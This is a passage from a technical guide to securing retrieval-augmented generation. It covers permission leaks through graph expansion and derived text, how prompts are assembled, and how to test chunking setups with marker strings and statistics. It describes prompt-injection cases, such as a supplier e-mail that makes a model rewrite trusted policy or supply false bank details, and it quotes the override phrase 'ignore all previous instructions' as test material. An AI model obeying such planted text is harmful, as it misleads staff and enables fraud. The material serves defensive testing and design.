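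Database researchers have studied a similar problem in XML, where elements nest like the sections of a document. *A Logical Formalization of a Secure XML Database* (2014) compares ways of giving each user a view with the forbidden parts removed. One model hides everything beneath a forbidden element, even parts the user is allowed to read. The paper also describes a placeholder that means "the label exists but you are not allowed to see it". In its example, a user is allowed to read patients' illnesses but not their names.

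A retrieval system can store each parent as a list of chunk identifiers and assemble the text for each user from the chunks that user may read. An employee would receive the handbook without the pay table, while someone in HR would receive the whole document. A placeholder used only for restricted text reveals that such text exists, so it is safer to use one neutral phrase, such as "text omitted", for all gaps, including those where the system left out irrelevant text.

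### Following links in a graph

Some systems also build a knowledge graph that links people, suppliers, projects and other named things to the chunks that mention them. After an ordinary search, the system finds the names in the retrieved chunks and follows their links to other chunks. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a combination of graph and vector search as markedly more accurate than searching separate chunks.

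The links can also cross permission boundaries. In *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, Thornton (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks what infrastructure a login service depends on. The search returns a document the engineer may read, but the graph links the login service to a supplier called CloudCorp, and CloudCorp to another organisation's confidential incident reports.

To measure how often this happens, Thornton generated 1,000 documents for four organisations that share a system. The splitter cut them into 300-token chunks with a 50-token overlap. The search retrieved ten chunks from those the user could read, and the system then followed links for up to two steps, adding up to 100 items. Thornton repeated the test on 50,000 Enron e-mails, treating departments as separate organisations, and on sections of annual reports from 20 companies, grouped by industry.

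| Collection | Questions that brought in forbidden text | Forbidden items per question | Total items per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated documents | 95.4% | 16.0 | 110 |
| Enron e-mails | 69.5% | 7.1 | 45 |
| Annual reports | 8.5% | 0.4 | 39 |

The search alone returned no forbidden text in any collection. The questions used for the first row were ordinary, and nobody had planted anything in the documents.

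Removing well-known shared names from the graph wouldn't solve the problem. In the generated documents, 175 of the 334 leaking questions passed through dates, sums of money and general terms that the software had extracted as names, rather than through any of the names that Thornton had deliberately shared between organisations. A better embedding model raised the share of leaking questions from 95.4% to 99.4%, because the more relevant chunks it retrieved mentioned more names.

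These rates probably overstate the harm. Thornton counts any text from another organisation as forbidden, even if its sensitivity label is "public". In the Enron collection, 92% of the e-mails had that label, so many of the leaks there may have been routine messages from another department.

The models repeated some of the forbidden material in their answers. A score for leaked names ranged from about 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the model and the collection.

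#### The permission check and its cost

Thornton's remedy checks the organisation and sensitivity labels of every item that the graph adds. For an item v and a user u, the condition is

$$\text{auth}(u,v)=(\text{org}_v=\text{org}_u)\ \wedge\ (\text{sensitivity}_v\le\text{clearance}_u)$$

With this check, no forbidden text reached the prompt in any of the three collections, and the typical delay didn't increase. The absence of leaks is unsurprising because the check removes the same items that the experiment counts as leaks. The experiment is more useful for showing how often leaks occur without the check and how much permitted material the check removes.

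In the generated collection, the number of permitted items per question fell from 94 to 56. Names such as CloudCorp belong to no single organisation, so their organisation label was blank and the check removed them all. Thornton acknowledges that this is equivalent to disabling the graph's links through names, and offers it as a minimum defence.

Although Thornton calls the remedy per-hop authorisation, the tested version follows all the links first and then removes forbidden items. Thornton expects that stopping at each forbidden item would be faster and just as secure. But chunks in this graph connect mainly through names with blank labels, so stopping at those names would probably also cut off much of the permitted text beyond them.

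A finer design would label each name with all the organisations whose documents mention it. The system could follow a link through CloudCorp if the user's organisation is on that list, then check each chunk it reaches. Thornton proposed this design but did not test it. A shared name, like an exact duplicate, can be visible to anyone who may read one of the documents containing it.

Each fact attached to a name needs its own label. In Thornton's system, the prompt shows up to three of a name's relationships, and one of them might come from a restricted file. An engineer might be allowed to know that CloudCorp is a supplier but not that the legal department is investigating it. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that graph systems may leak less raw text than ordinary ones but are significantly more vulnerable to the extraction of names and relationships.

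The leaks also stopped when Thornton let the system follow links for only one step, or let the graph add no more than 25 items. But forbidden chunks were always exactly two steps away in these graphs, because every route ran from a chunk to a name to another chunk. In a graph with direct links between documents, one step could be enough to cross a boundary.

The sources disagree about what happens when labels are wrong. Thornton randomly changed the sensitivity labels of up to 5% of items and found no leakage, but the survey *Protection Is Not One Event* cites Thornton as finding that such defences remain vulnerable when 5–10% of labels are wrong. The survey may be referring to a different paper by Thornton. Thornton's finding of no leakage is weak evidence that the check tolerates labelling errors, because the organisation labels, which provide most of the protection, remained correct.

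### Text made from restricted text

A system can also disclose restricted material through text that a model wrote after reading it. The safe rule is to give any text the model writes the strictest secrecy label and the lowest trust label of everything it read. This includes material that seems to have had no effect, since nobody can reliably tell from the finished text which inputs influenced it.

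#### Context sentences and summaries

A model that has read the whole handbook might write this context sentence for the second leave chunk: "This passage explains how leave carries over and comes before the pay bands, which run from £28,000 to £94,000." If the system stores this sentence under the chunk's "all staff" label, every employee can learn the salary range without retrieving the pay table.

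Applying the rule after adding context is safe but overly restrictive. A context sentence written from the whole handbook is HR-only and untrusted, because the model's input included both the pay table and the supplier's e-mail. If the system adds such a sentence to every chunk and then labels each chunk accordingly, staff lose access to all 1,400 tokens of company policy.

It is better to limit what the model reads in the first place. For the leave and expenses chunks, it could read only the 1,400 tokens of policy that the company wrote for all staff. The context sentences it writes would then have the same label as the chunks, and no policy text would be withheld.

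Limiting the input also protects the trust boundary. If the model reads the supplier's e-mail while writing context for the expenses policy, an instruction in the e-mail could make it write "This policy has been replaced by the supplier's notice below." The attacker's claim would then appear at the start of a trusted chunk, and later searches would return it as company text.

Summaries need the same treatment, so a summary of the whole handbook is HR-only even if it doesn't mention pay. The company should make a separate summary for staff from the text they are allowed to read. This rule will sometimes be too strict, as when HR wants to publish an average salary calculated from restricted figures. A person with authority over the data can then approve the wording and give it a new label. A model shouldn't make that decision, because the restricted text in its input may contain instructions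 to approve the release.

#### Cached answers

The label on a cached answer has to reflect every chunk in the prompt that produced it, including chunks that the answer doesn't cite. Suppose someone in HR asks about carrying over leave, and the search also retrieves the pay table. The answer may mention only leave, but the system should store it as HR-only. An employee outside HR who asks the same question will need a new answer.

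The cache divided by access class, described earlier, avoids most of these mistakes. The system still has to check the user's current permissions before returning a stored answer, because the user may have lost access since it was written. Earlier conversation turns that stay in the prompt after a user's permissions change need the same check.

#### Embeddings

Late chunking may let the pay table influence the embedding of a leave chunk. This possible leak is inferred from how the method works. An employee who could see similarity scores might notice that the leave chunk matches some salary questions better than expected. Someone who obtained the embeddings might learn more.

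Ordinary embeddings have the same problem if the system embeds a chunk together with a context sentence based on restricted text. In both cases, the remedy is to compute the embedding only from text that every permitted reader of the chunk may see.

### Assembling the prompt

After these checks, the system has a set of passages that the user is allowed to read, but the company may trust some of their authors more than others. The way the system arranges the passages can still mislead the model.

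Many systems merge adjacent chunks when a search returns both, to remove repeated text and make the passage easier to follow. In the handbook, this could join the expenses policy to the supplier's e-mail. All staff may read both, so a permission check would allow the merge. The model would then receive 900 tokens of continuous text in which the company's rule on new bank details is followed directly by the supplier's notice of new bank details.

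The system should merge chunks only if they come from the same document version and have the same readers and author. All other passages should stay separate, each with a short source label. The expenses policy might be labelled "Staff handbook, third edition, written by the company", and the e-mail "E-mail from a supplier, written outside the company". A program should take this information from the index, because whoever wrote a passage could have put a false source in its text.

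Source information kept for citations may not be enough to tell whether surrounding text crosses a boundary. *Development of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Virtual Assistant for Enhanced Information Discovery* (Guy, Yablonski and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for staff and scientists at the Rubin Observatory in Chile. The prototype stores each chunk with its web address, document identifier, page number and creation date, and returns these with the text. These fields help a reader find the original, but they don't record who may read the text or who wrote it.

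Authorship also matters within one organisation, as the observatory's needs show. Guy and colleagues explain that answering a question about observing strategy might require a technical report, a record of the commands staff ran and a workplace chat on Slack. A model should be able to distinguish the approved strategy from a colleague's suggestion in the chat.

#### What separators can do

Engineers often put a separator before and after each passage and tell the model to treat everything between the separators as information, not instructions. An attacker who knows the separator can include it in an e-mail, followed by text that claims to be company policy. Using a new random separator for each prompt prevents this, since the attacker can't know it in advance.

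A model can ignore a separator even if an attacker can't forge it. The model reads the instructions, source labels and passages as one sequence of tokens, so planted text can still influence what it writes. Separators and labels help the model attribute statements correctly and help auditors read saved prompts, but they don't replace removing forbidden text or restricting what the model can do.

Xu and colleagues describe two defences that separate the passages more strictly. SDAG limits the model's attention between documents, while RobustRAG processes each passage in isolation and then combines the results. RobustRAG can guarantee a correct answer to some questions if only a limited number of passages are malicious. The share of questions with this guarantee was 69–71% on one set and 31–38% on another.

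Processing passages in isolation can separate evidence that belongs together. If the £500 payment rule and its exception are in separate passages, the first passage alone supports paying an invoice with new bank details. Engineers who use this approach should rejoin trusted chunks from the same section before isolating the passages.

### Enforcing labels outside the model

A system can enforce source labels more reliably if an ordinary program tracks them and decides which actions to allow. If the model then misreads or ignores a label, the decision doesn't change. FIDES, the agent by Costa and colleagues described earlier, works this way. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google DeepMind and other institutions, also separates planning from reading untrusted text.

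Suppose an employee asks an assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice, and the search returns the fraudulent notice of new bank details.

FIDES combines the labels of everything the planning model has read. Once the model reads the supplier's e-mail, its context becomes untrusted, and a policy can then block payments. To avoid this, the agent can store the e-mail in a variable, which the planning model can refer to without reading its contents.

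In CaMeL, one model sees only the employee's request and writes a short program, which might find the invoice, read the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model, which can't take actions, reads the e-mail and extracts the values. The e-mail therefore can't add a step to the program, but it can still supply a false account number. To guard against this, the software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks it against a policy before paying. The policy could require the account number to come from the company's own supplier records.

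Both designs have drawbacks. Someone has to write a policy for each consequential action, and CaMeL needs an extra model call to read untrusted text. Tasks such as "do what the supplier asks in this e-mail" are difficult because the plan depends on text that the planning model shouldn't follow. The system must then refuse the task or ask a person to approve the steps.

Labels that apply to the whole prompt can also block a lot of legitimate work. If each retrieved passage has a 10% chance of coming from outside, independently of the others, 57% of prompts with eight passages contain at least one untrusted passage. Adding a neighbour on each side of every passage brings the total to 24 passages and the figure to 92%. The real increase should be smaller because neighbours often have the same author, but adding text that the question doesn't need will still lead to more refused actions and requests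 for approval.

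## Testing a chunking configuration

A system can cut a document in the wrong place, lose a label or add a neighbouring chunk that the user isn't allowed to see, and still give fluent answers, so its engineers may not notice for months. They can find such faults by loading documents with known contents into a copy of the system, asking questions as different users, and checking what text reaches the prompt. If the prompt contains a salary that the user isn't allowed to see, the system has failed, even if the model's answer doesn't mention it. Checking prompts also takes much less work than generating answers and grading them.

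### Building the test set

The test documents should come from the organisation itself, because the best chunk size and the error rates of detectors varied widely between collections in published tests. The set needs at least these materials:

- Files with more than one label, such as the handbook. Someone who knows each file marks where every part begins and ends, who may read it and who wrote it. Character positions are safer than token positions, which change with the tokenizer.
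- Rules with exceptions at different distances, from the next sentence to another chapter.
- Quoted hostile messages, such as the fraud-training example, together with the warnings that explain them.
- Outside messages that contain a harmless instruction, such as a request to end the answer with "blue lantern 52".
- Restricted text with marker strings that appear nowhere else in the collection.

Rows for invented employees make good markers in a pay table. A row that gives Orla Penhallow a salary of £61,370 resembles the rows around it, so it should barely change a chunk's embedding, while a random string of letters might change it more. The tester should replace existing rows instead of adding new ones, since extra text would move every later chunk boundary.

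One marker per table is too few. If the only marker is in the last row of the handbook's pay table, plain 512-token splitting can put the first 124 tokens of salary data in an employee's prompt without triggering the test. If markers of m tokens begin every d tokens, any run of at least d + m − 1 tokens between the first and last markers contains a complete marker. For example, with 10-token marker rows that begin every 20 tokens, the test would catch any leak of 29 or more consecutive tokens between the first and last markers.

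The test files also need to be ranked against other documents, so it is better to add them to a copy of the real collection. A prompt with room for 2,048 tokens of retrieved text could hold the whole handbook, so a search over that file alone would return all of it under any configuration. The copy needs the same protection as the original, and the markers should stay out of the live index, where someone might mistake an invented salary for a real one.

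The tester can take ordinary questions from the search log and write others aimed at each rule and restricted passage. The tester should ask every question about restricted text twice, once as an ordinary employee and once as someone in HR. If the marker is missing from both prompts, the test doesn't show whether permissions kept it from the employee, because the search may have ranked it too low.

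### Five measures

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mixed chunks | Chunks that contain text with different readers or text from both sides of a trust boundary | All chunks in the index |
| 2. Rules without exceptions | Prompts that contain a rule but lack all or part of its exception | Prompts that contain the rule |
| 3. Restricted markers | Questions from unauthorised users that bring a restricted marker into the prompt | All test questions from those users |
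| 4. Outside markers | Ordinary questions that bring an outside marker instruction into the prompt | All ordinary questions |
| 5a. Detector catches | Marker instructions that the detector flags | All marker instructions scanned |
| 5b. False alarms | Harmless documents that the detector flags | All harmless documents scanned |

The first measure doesn't require test questions. A program can compare the hand-marked positions with every chunk in the index and count how many permission boundaries and how many trust boundaries fall inside chunks. It shouldn't rely on the labels the system stored, because they may be wrong. If a parser attributes a supplier's message to a manager, a chunk that mixes text from both will look uniform.

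For rules, the denominator includes only prompts that contain the rule. Otherwise a search that never found the expenses policy would get a perfect score. The tester should also report how often the rule reached the prompt. The exception can come from a separate chunk. For a quoted hostile message, the warning counts as the exception.

The third measure applies to the finished prompt, after any expansion. If an outside company runs the reranker, the tester should also check the candidates the system sends to it.

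For the fourth measure, ordinary questions are those that don't ask about correspondence. The marker messages contain no wording chosen to make the search retrieve them, so a prepared attacker would probably exceed the measured rate.

Harmless markers complicate the fifth measure, because a detector that judges intent may be right to ignore a polite request for a phrase. The tester therefore also needs realistic hostile instructions, some without stock phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", and should run them in an isolated copy where the model has no tools. The tester should count false alarms per document as well as per window, because a detector with even a small error rate per window can flag most long documents.

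### Comparing configurations fairly

A comparison should change one setting at a time. If an engineer adds an overlap and a reranker together and fewer restricted markers reach the prompt, the result doesn't show which change helped.

The amount of retrieved text has to stay the same too. Plain 512-token splitting divides the handbook into chunks that average 500 tokens, while cutting at label changes first produces chunks that average 400. If the system retrieved four chunks each time, the second configuration would put about a fifth less text in the prompt and might leak less for that reason alone. The tester should add chunks to the prompt in rank order up to a fixed number of tokens, such as 2,048, and skip any chunk that doesn't fit.

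A good result may still come from chunk boundaries that happened to fall in good places. To check, the tester can shorten the first chunk of each document, which shifts all the later boundaries. For 512-token chunks, eight offsets spaced 64 tokens apart are enough for a first look.

Attackers can prepare for shifted cuts too. When Nie and colleagues tuned text for their chunk-aware attack, they moved the chunk boundaries at random and penalised the average change in the match with the question:

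$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[\,|s(q,c)-s(q,\tilde c)|\,\right]$$

Here, s is the similarity score, q is the question, c is the original chunk, and c̃ is the chunk after its boundary moves by a random offset δ. A configuration that keeps planted text out of the prompt at only one offset would give little protection against text prepared this way. The same formula also applies to an organisation's own rules. A large value for the invoice rule would mean that small edits earlier in the handbook could affect whether staff find that rule.

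Each configuration needs four runs at each offset: with neither reranking nor expansion, with each alone, and with both. A reranker may promote the half of a rule that answers the question directly, and expansion may restore the missing half or bring in the pay table. Testing three configurations at eight offsets therefore takes 96 runs. An engineer can reduce that number by running all the offsets on the plain search first, then testing reranking and expansion only on the configurations that do well.

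### Three configurations on the handbook

The handbook shows the effects of chunk boundaries alone, before any search. The last three rows give the results of applying the strictest-label rule to the 1,400 tokens of leave and expenses policy, counting each token once even if overlapping chunks repeat it.

| | 512 tokens, no overlap | 512 tokens, overlap of 64 | Label changes first, limit of 512 |
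|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed chunks | 3 (75%) | 3 (60%) | 0 |
| Chunks that join pay data to policy | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Invoice rule and exception whole in one chunk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fraudulent notice whole in one chunk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policy tokens withheld from staff | 824 | 632 | 0 |
| Policy tokens staff can retrieve only as untrusted text | 64 | 256 | 0 |
| Policy tokens staff can retrieve as trusted text | 512 | 512 | 1,400 |

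Adding the overlap lowers the share of mixed chunks from 75% to 60% only because it creates an extra chunk. The number of mixed chunks stays the same, so the tester should report that number next to the percentage.

The overlap also keeps the invoice rule whole, but in an untrusted chunk that also contains the supplier's whole notice of new bank details. As the last two rows show, the overlap moved 192 tokens from "withheld" to "untrusted", and staff can still retrieve only 512 tokens of policy as trusted text.

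Cutting at label changes first does best on every row except the one about the fraudulent notice, which stays whole in all three configurations. Limits on outside text are needed to keep that notice out of answers about company policy, and the fourth measure would show whether those limits work.

#### Shifting the offset

A 512-token chunk is mixed if it starts at any of the 1,211 positions from token 390 to token 1,600, because it then includes at least one of the handbook's three label changes. Without overlap, chunks start 512 tokens apart, and three of them are mixed at 187 of the 512 possible offsets and two at the other 325. With the overlap, chunks start 448 tokens apart, and three are mixed at 315 of the 448 possible offsets and two at the other 133.

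Mixed chunks average 2.37 without overlap and 2.70 with it. Both configurations have three at the default offset, so that offset alone does not show that overlap usually makes mixing slightly worse.

Testing only at the default offset also exaggerates how much the overlap helps the invoice rule. The overlap reduces the share of offsets at which the splitter separates the rule from its exception from 16% (80 of 512) to 3.6% (16 of 448). The default is one of the 80, so a test there would suggest that the rule is always separated from its exception without overlap.

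Label-first splitting produces no mixed chunks at any offset. It keeps the invoice rule whole only because the 500-token expenses policy fits within the 512-token limit. If someone added 43 to 122 tokens before the rule in that section, a plain cut at the limit would separate the rule from part of its exception. Cutting between paragraphs would prevent this if the rule and its exception are in the same paragraph. A tester can look for such cases by lengthening sections of the test files and splitting them again.

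### How many questions are enough

Suppose an auditor asks 300 questions as ordinary employees and finds no restricted marker in any prompt. The leak rate could still be above zero. If each question leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no leaks in n questions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

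$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If 300 questions produce no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate is 0.99%. For a large number of questions n, the limit is close to 3/n. A system that answers 2,000 such questions a day could pass the test and still leak about 20 times a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 questions without a leak. If the auditor finds one leak in 300 questions, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

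The calculation assumes independent trials, and questions about the same file are rarely independent. Thirty questions about the handbook may all retrieve the same few chunks. A standard correction from survey statistics estimates how many independent questions a clustered sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where m is the number of questions per file and ρ is the correlation between the results of two questions about the same file. With ten files, 30 questions each and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 questions are worth about 44, and the limit rises from 1% to 6.6%. If all the questions about a file always gave the same result, there would be only ten independent trials and the limit would be 26%. A test with no leaks gives no way to estimate ρ, so the auditor has to assume a value. Adding more files helps more than adding questions about the same ones.

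To compare two configurations, the tester should run the same questions through both and focus on the questions whose results differ. Suppose eight questions leak only under the old configuration and one leaks only under the new one. If the two configurations were equally leaky and the questions were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence of an improvement, even though the overall leak rates might differ by only two or three percentage points.

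If the hand-marked boundaries cover the whole collection, a program can check that every chunk containing restricted text has a restricted label, including chunks that no test question retrieved. This check can't show that the search applies the labels, so the auditor still needs the test questions.

### When to test again

A passing result applies only to the system that the engineer tested. These changes call for a new test:

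| Change | What it can break |
|---|---|
| New parser | Comments, headings and quoted messages may come out as one stretch of text with one author |
| New splitter | Every cut can move, so rules and identifiers can break in new places |
| New embedding model | The ranking changes, and a new tokenizer can move the cuts even if the limit stays at 512 |
| New connector to a source of files | Permissions may arrive in another format, late or not at all |
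| New permission scheme | A section that had one label may now need two |

The last change is easy to overlook because it doesn't alter the text. If the company decides that contractors may read most of the expenses policy but not the paragraph on company credit cards, the 500-token chunk becomes mixed. Updating its stored label to protect that paragraph would also hide the rest of the policy from contractors, so the engineer has to split the section again.

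Ordinary edits can also change where a file is split. Running the whole test after every edit would be excessive, but the system can repeat the first measure on each changed file and check that marked rules are still in the same chunk as their exceptions.

#### Replacing the old chunks

Changing the splitter's settings doesn't change chunks already in the index. Each stored embedding represents the text of an old chunk, and the database can't recalculate it for new boundaries. The engineer has to split the source documents again, embed the new chunks and remove the old ones.

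Old chunks can remain if the system only adds or overwrites entries. Suppose it names chunks by document and position, starting with "handbook-1", and the engineer replaces 16 chunks of 128 tokens with the five label-first chunks. The new entries overwrite the first five. Entries 6 to 16 remain, including 8, 9 and 13, the three mixed chunks that the new splitter was supposed to eliminate.

Naming chunks by a hash, a short code computed from their text, can fail too. When the engineer replaces the four plain 512-token chunks, the first chunk keeps its name because its text is the same in both configurations. The other three old chunks, all mixed, stay in the index with the new ones, for a total of eight, so an employee's question about leave can still retrieve salary data.

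The safest method is to build a new index beside the old one, run the test on it, switch searches to it and then delete the old index. Storing the splitter's version with each chunk lets a program confirm that no chunks from the earlier version remain. The tester can also search for the exact text of an old mixed chunk. Cached answers and stored summaries also need clearing, because the system may have built them from the old chunks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* also advises operators to purge outdated embeddings.

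### What guidance and benchmarks cover

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) has a separate entry for retrieval in its risk list, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. The entry recommends permission-aware databases, checks on sources, labels for data combined from several places, and permanent logs of retrieval. One scenario involves a CV containing white text on a white background, with instructions for the model to recommend the candidate. The entry doesn't mention chunk size, overlap or boundaries, and it sets no rates or sample sizes for a test.

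OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list in August. The scope of the retrieval entry is unchanged, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). A separate OWASP guide to data security calls for AI-specific security testing, according to OWASP's summary.

The table compares the five measures with this guidance and with published experiments. A tester could reuse methods from the experiments, though few of them varied the splitter.

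| Measure | 2025 OWASP entry | Nearest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed chunks | Partly: it advises labelling combined data | None found |
| Rules without exceptions | No | MemFail, which checks for a rule's condition in memory systems |
| Restricted markers | Yes, as a recommendation to control access | Arceo and Narsing, with one owner per document; Thornton, after expansion through a graph |
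| Outside markers | Partly: it advises checking sources | Neural Exec, which counts complete planted instructions after splitting and search |
| Detector catches and false alarms | Partly: it advises detecting hidden text | LongPIBench and the contract study by Heimann and colleagues |

There is little research on security evaluation in general. Of the 135 works that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 15 are mainly about evaluation. Only one of those 15 centres on attacks with a broad target, such as many unknown future questions, compared with 31 of the 64 works on attacks. The outside-marker measure addresses this neglected kind of attack, because a tester can't know which questions employees will ask. The survey is weaker evidence that tests of rules and exceptions are lacking, because it deliberately left out benchmarks of ordinary answer quality, which might include such tests.

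#### Leaks that leave the prompt clean

Accounts of the 2026 edition describe a leak that all five measures would miss. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that when several customers share a system, authentication alone may not stop an attacker from learning something about another customer's documents. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, HackerDNA, which offers security training, advises testers to request content they shouldn't see and measure the number of results, their scores and the response time, because late filtering can reveal restricted documents through all three.

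A stricter version of this test uses two copies of the index that are identical except that one lacks the restricted text. The tester asks both copies the same questions with an ordinary employee's permissions. If the system checks permissions before ranking, and restricted text hasn't influenced any permitted chunk, both copies should return the same chunks with the same scores. A difference could mean that the system filters results after ranking, that a model read the pay table before writing a context sentence, or that late chunking crossed a permission boundary.

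Some differences have other causes. Many large vector databases use approximate search, which can give different results between builds of an index, so the tester should use exact search or first compare two builds of the same documents. Keyword search often gives more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection, so removing the pay table may slightly change the scores of permitted chunks. An employee who can see those scores could learn a little about the restricted text, and hiding the scores from users would prevent this.
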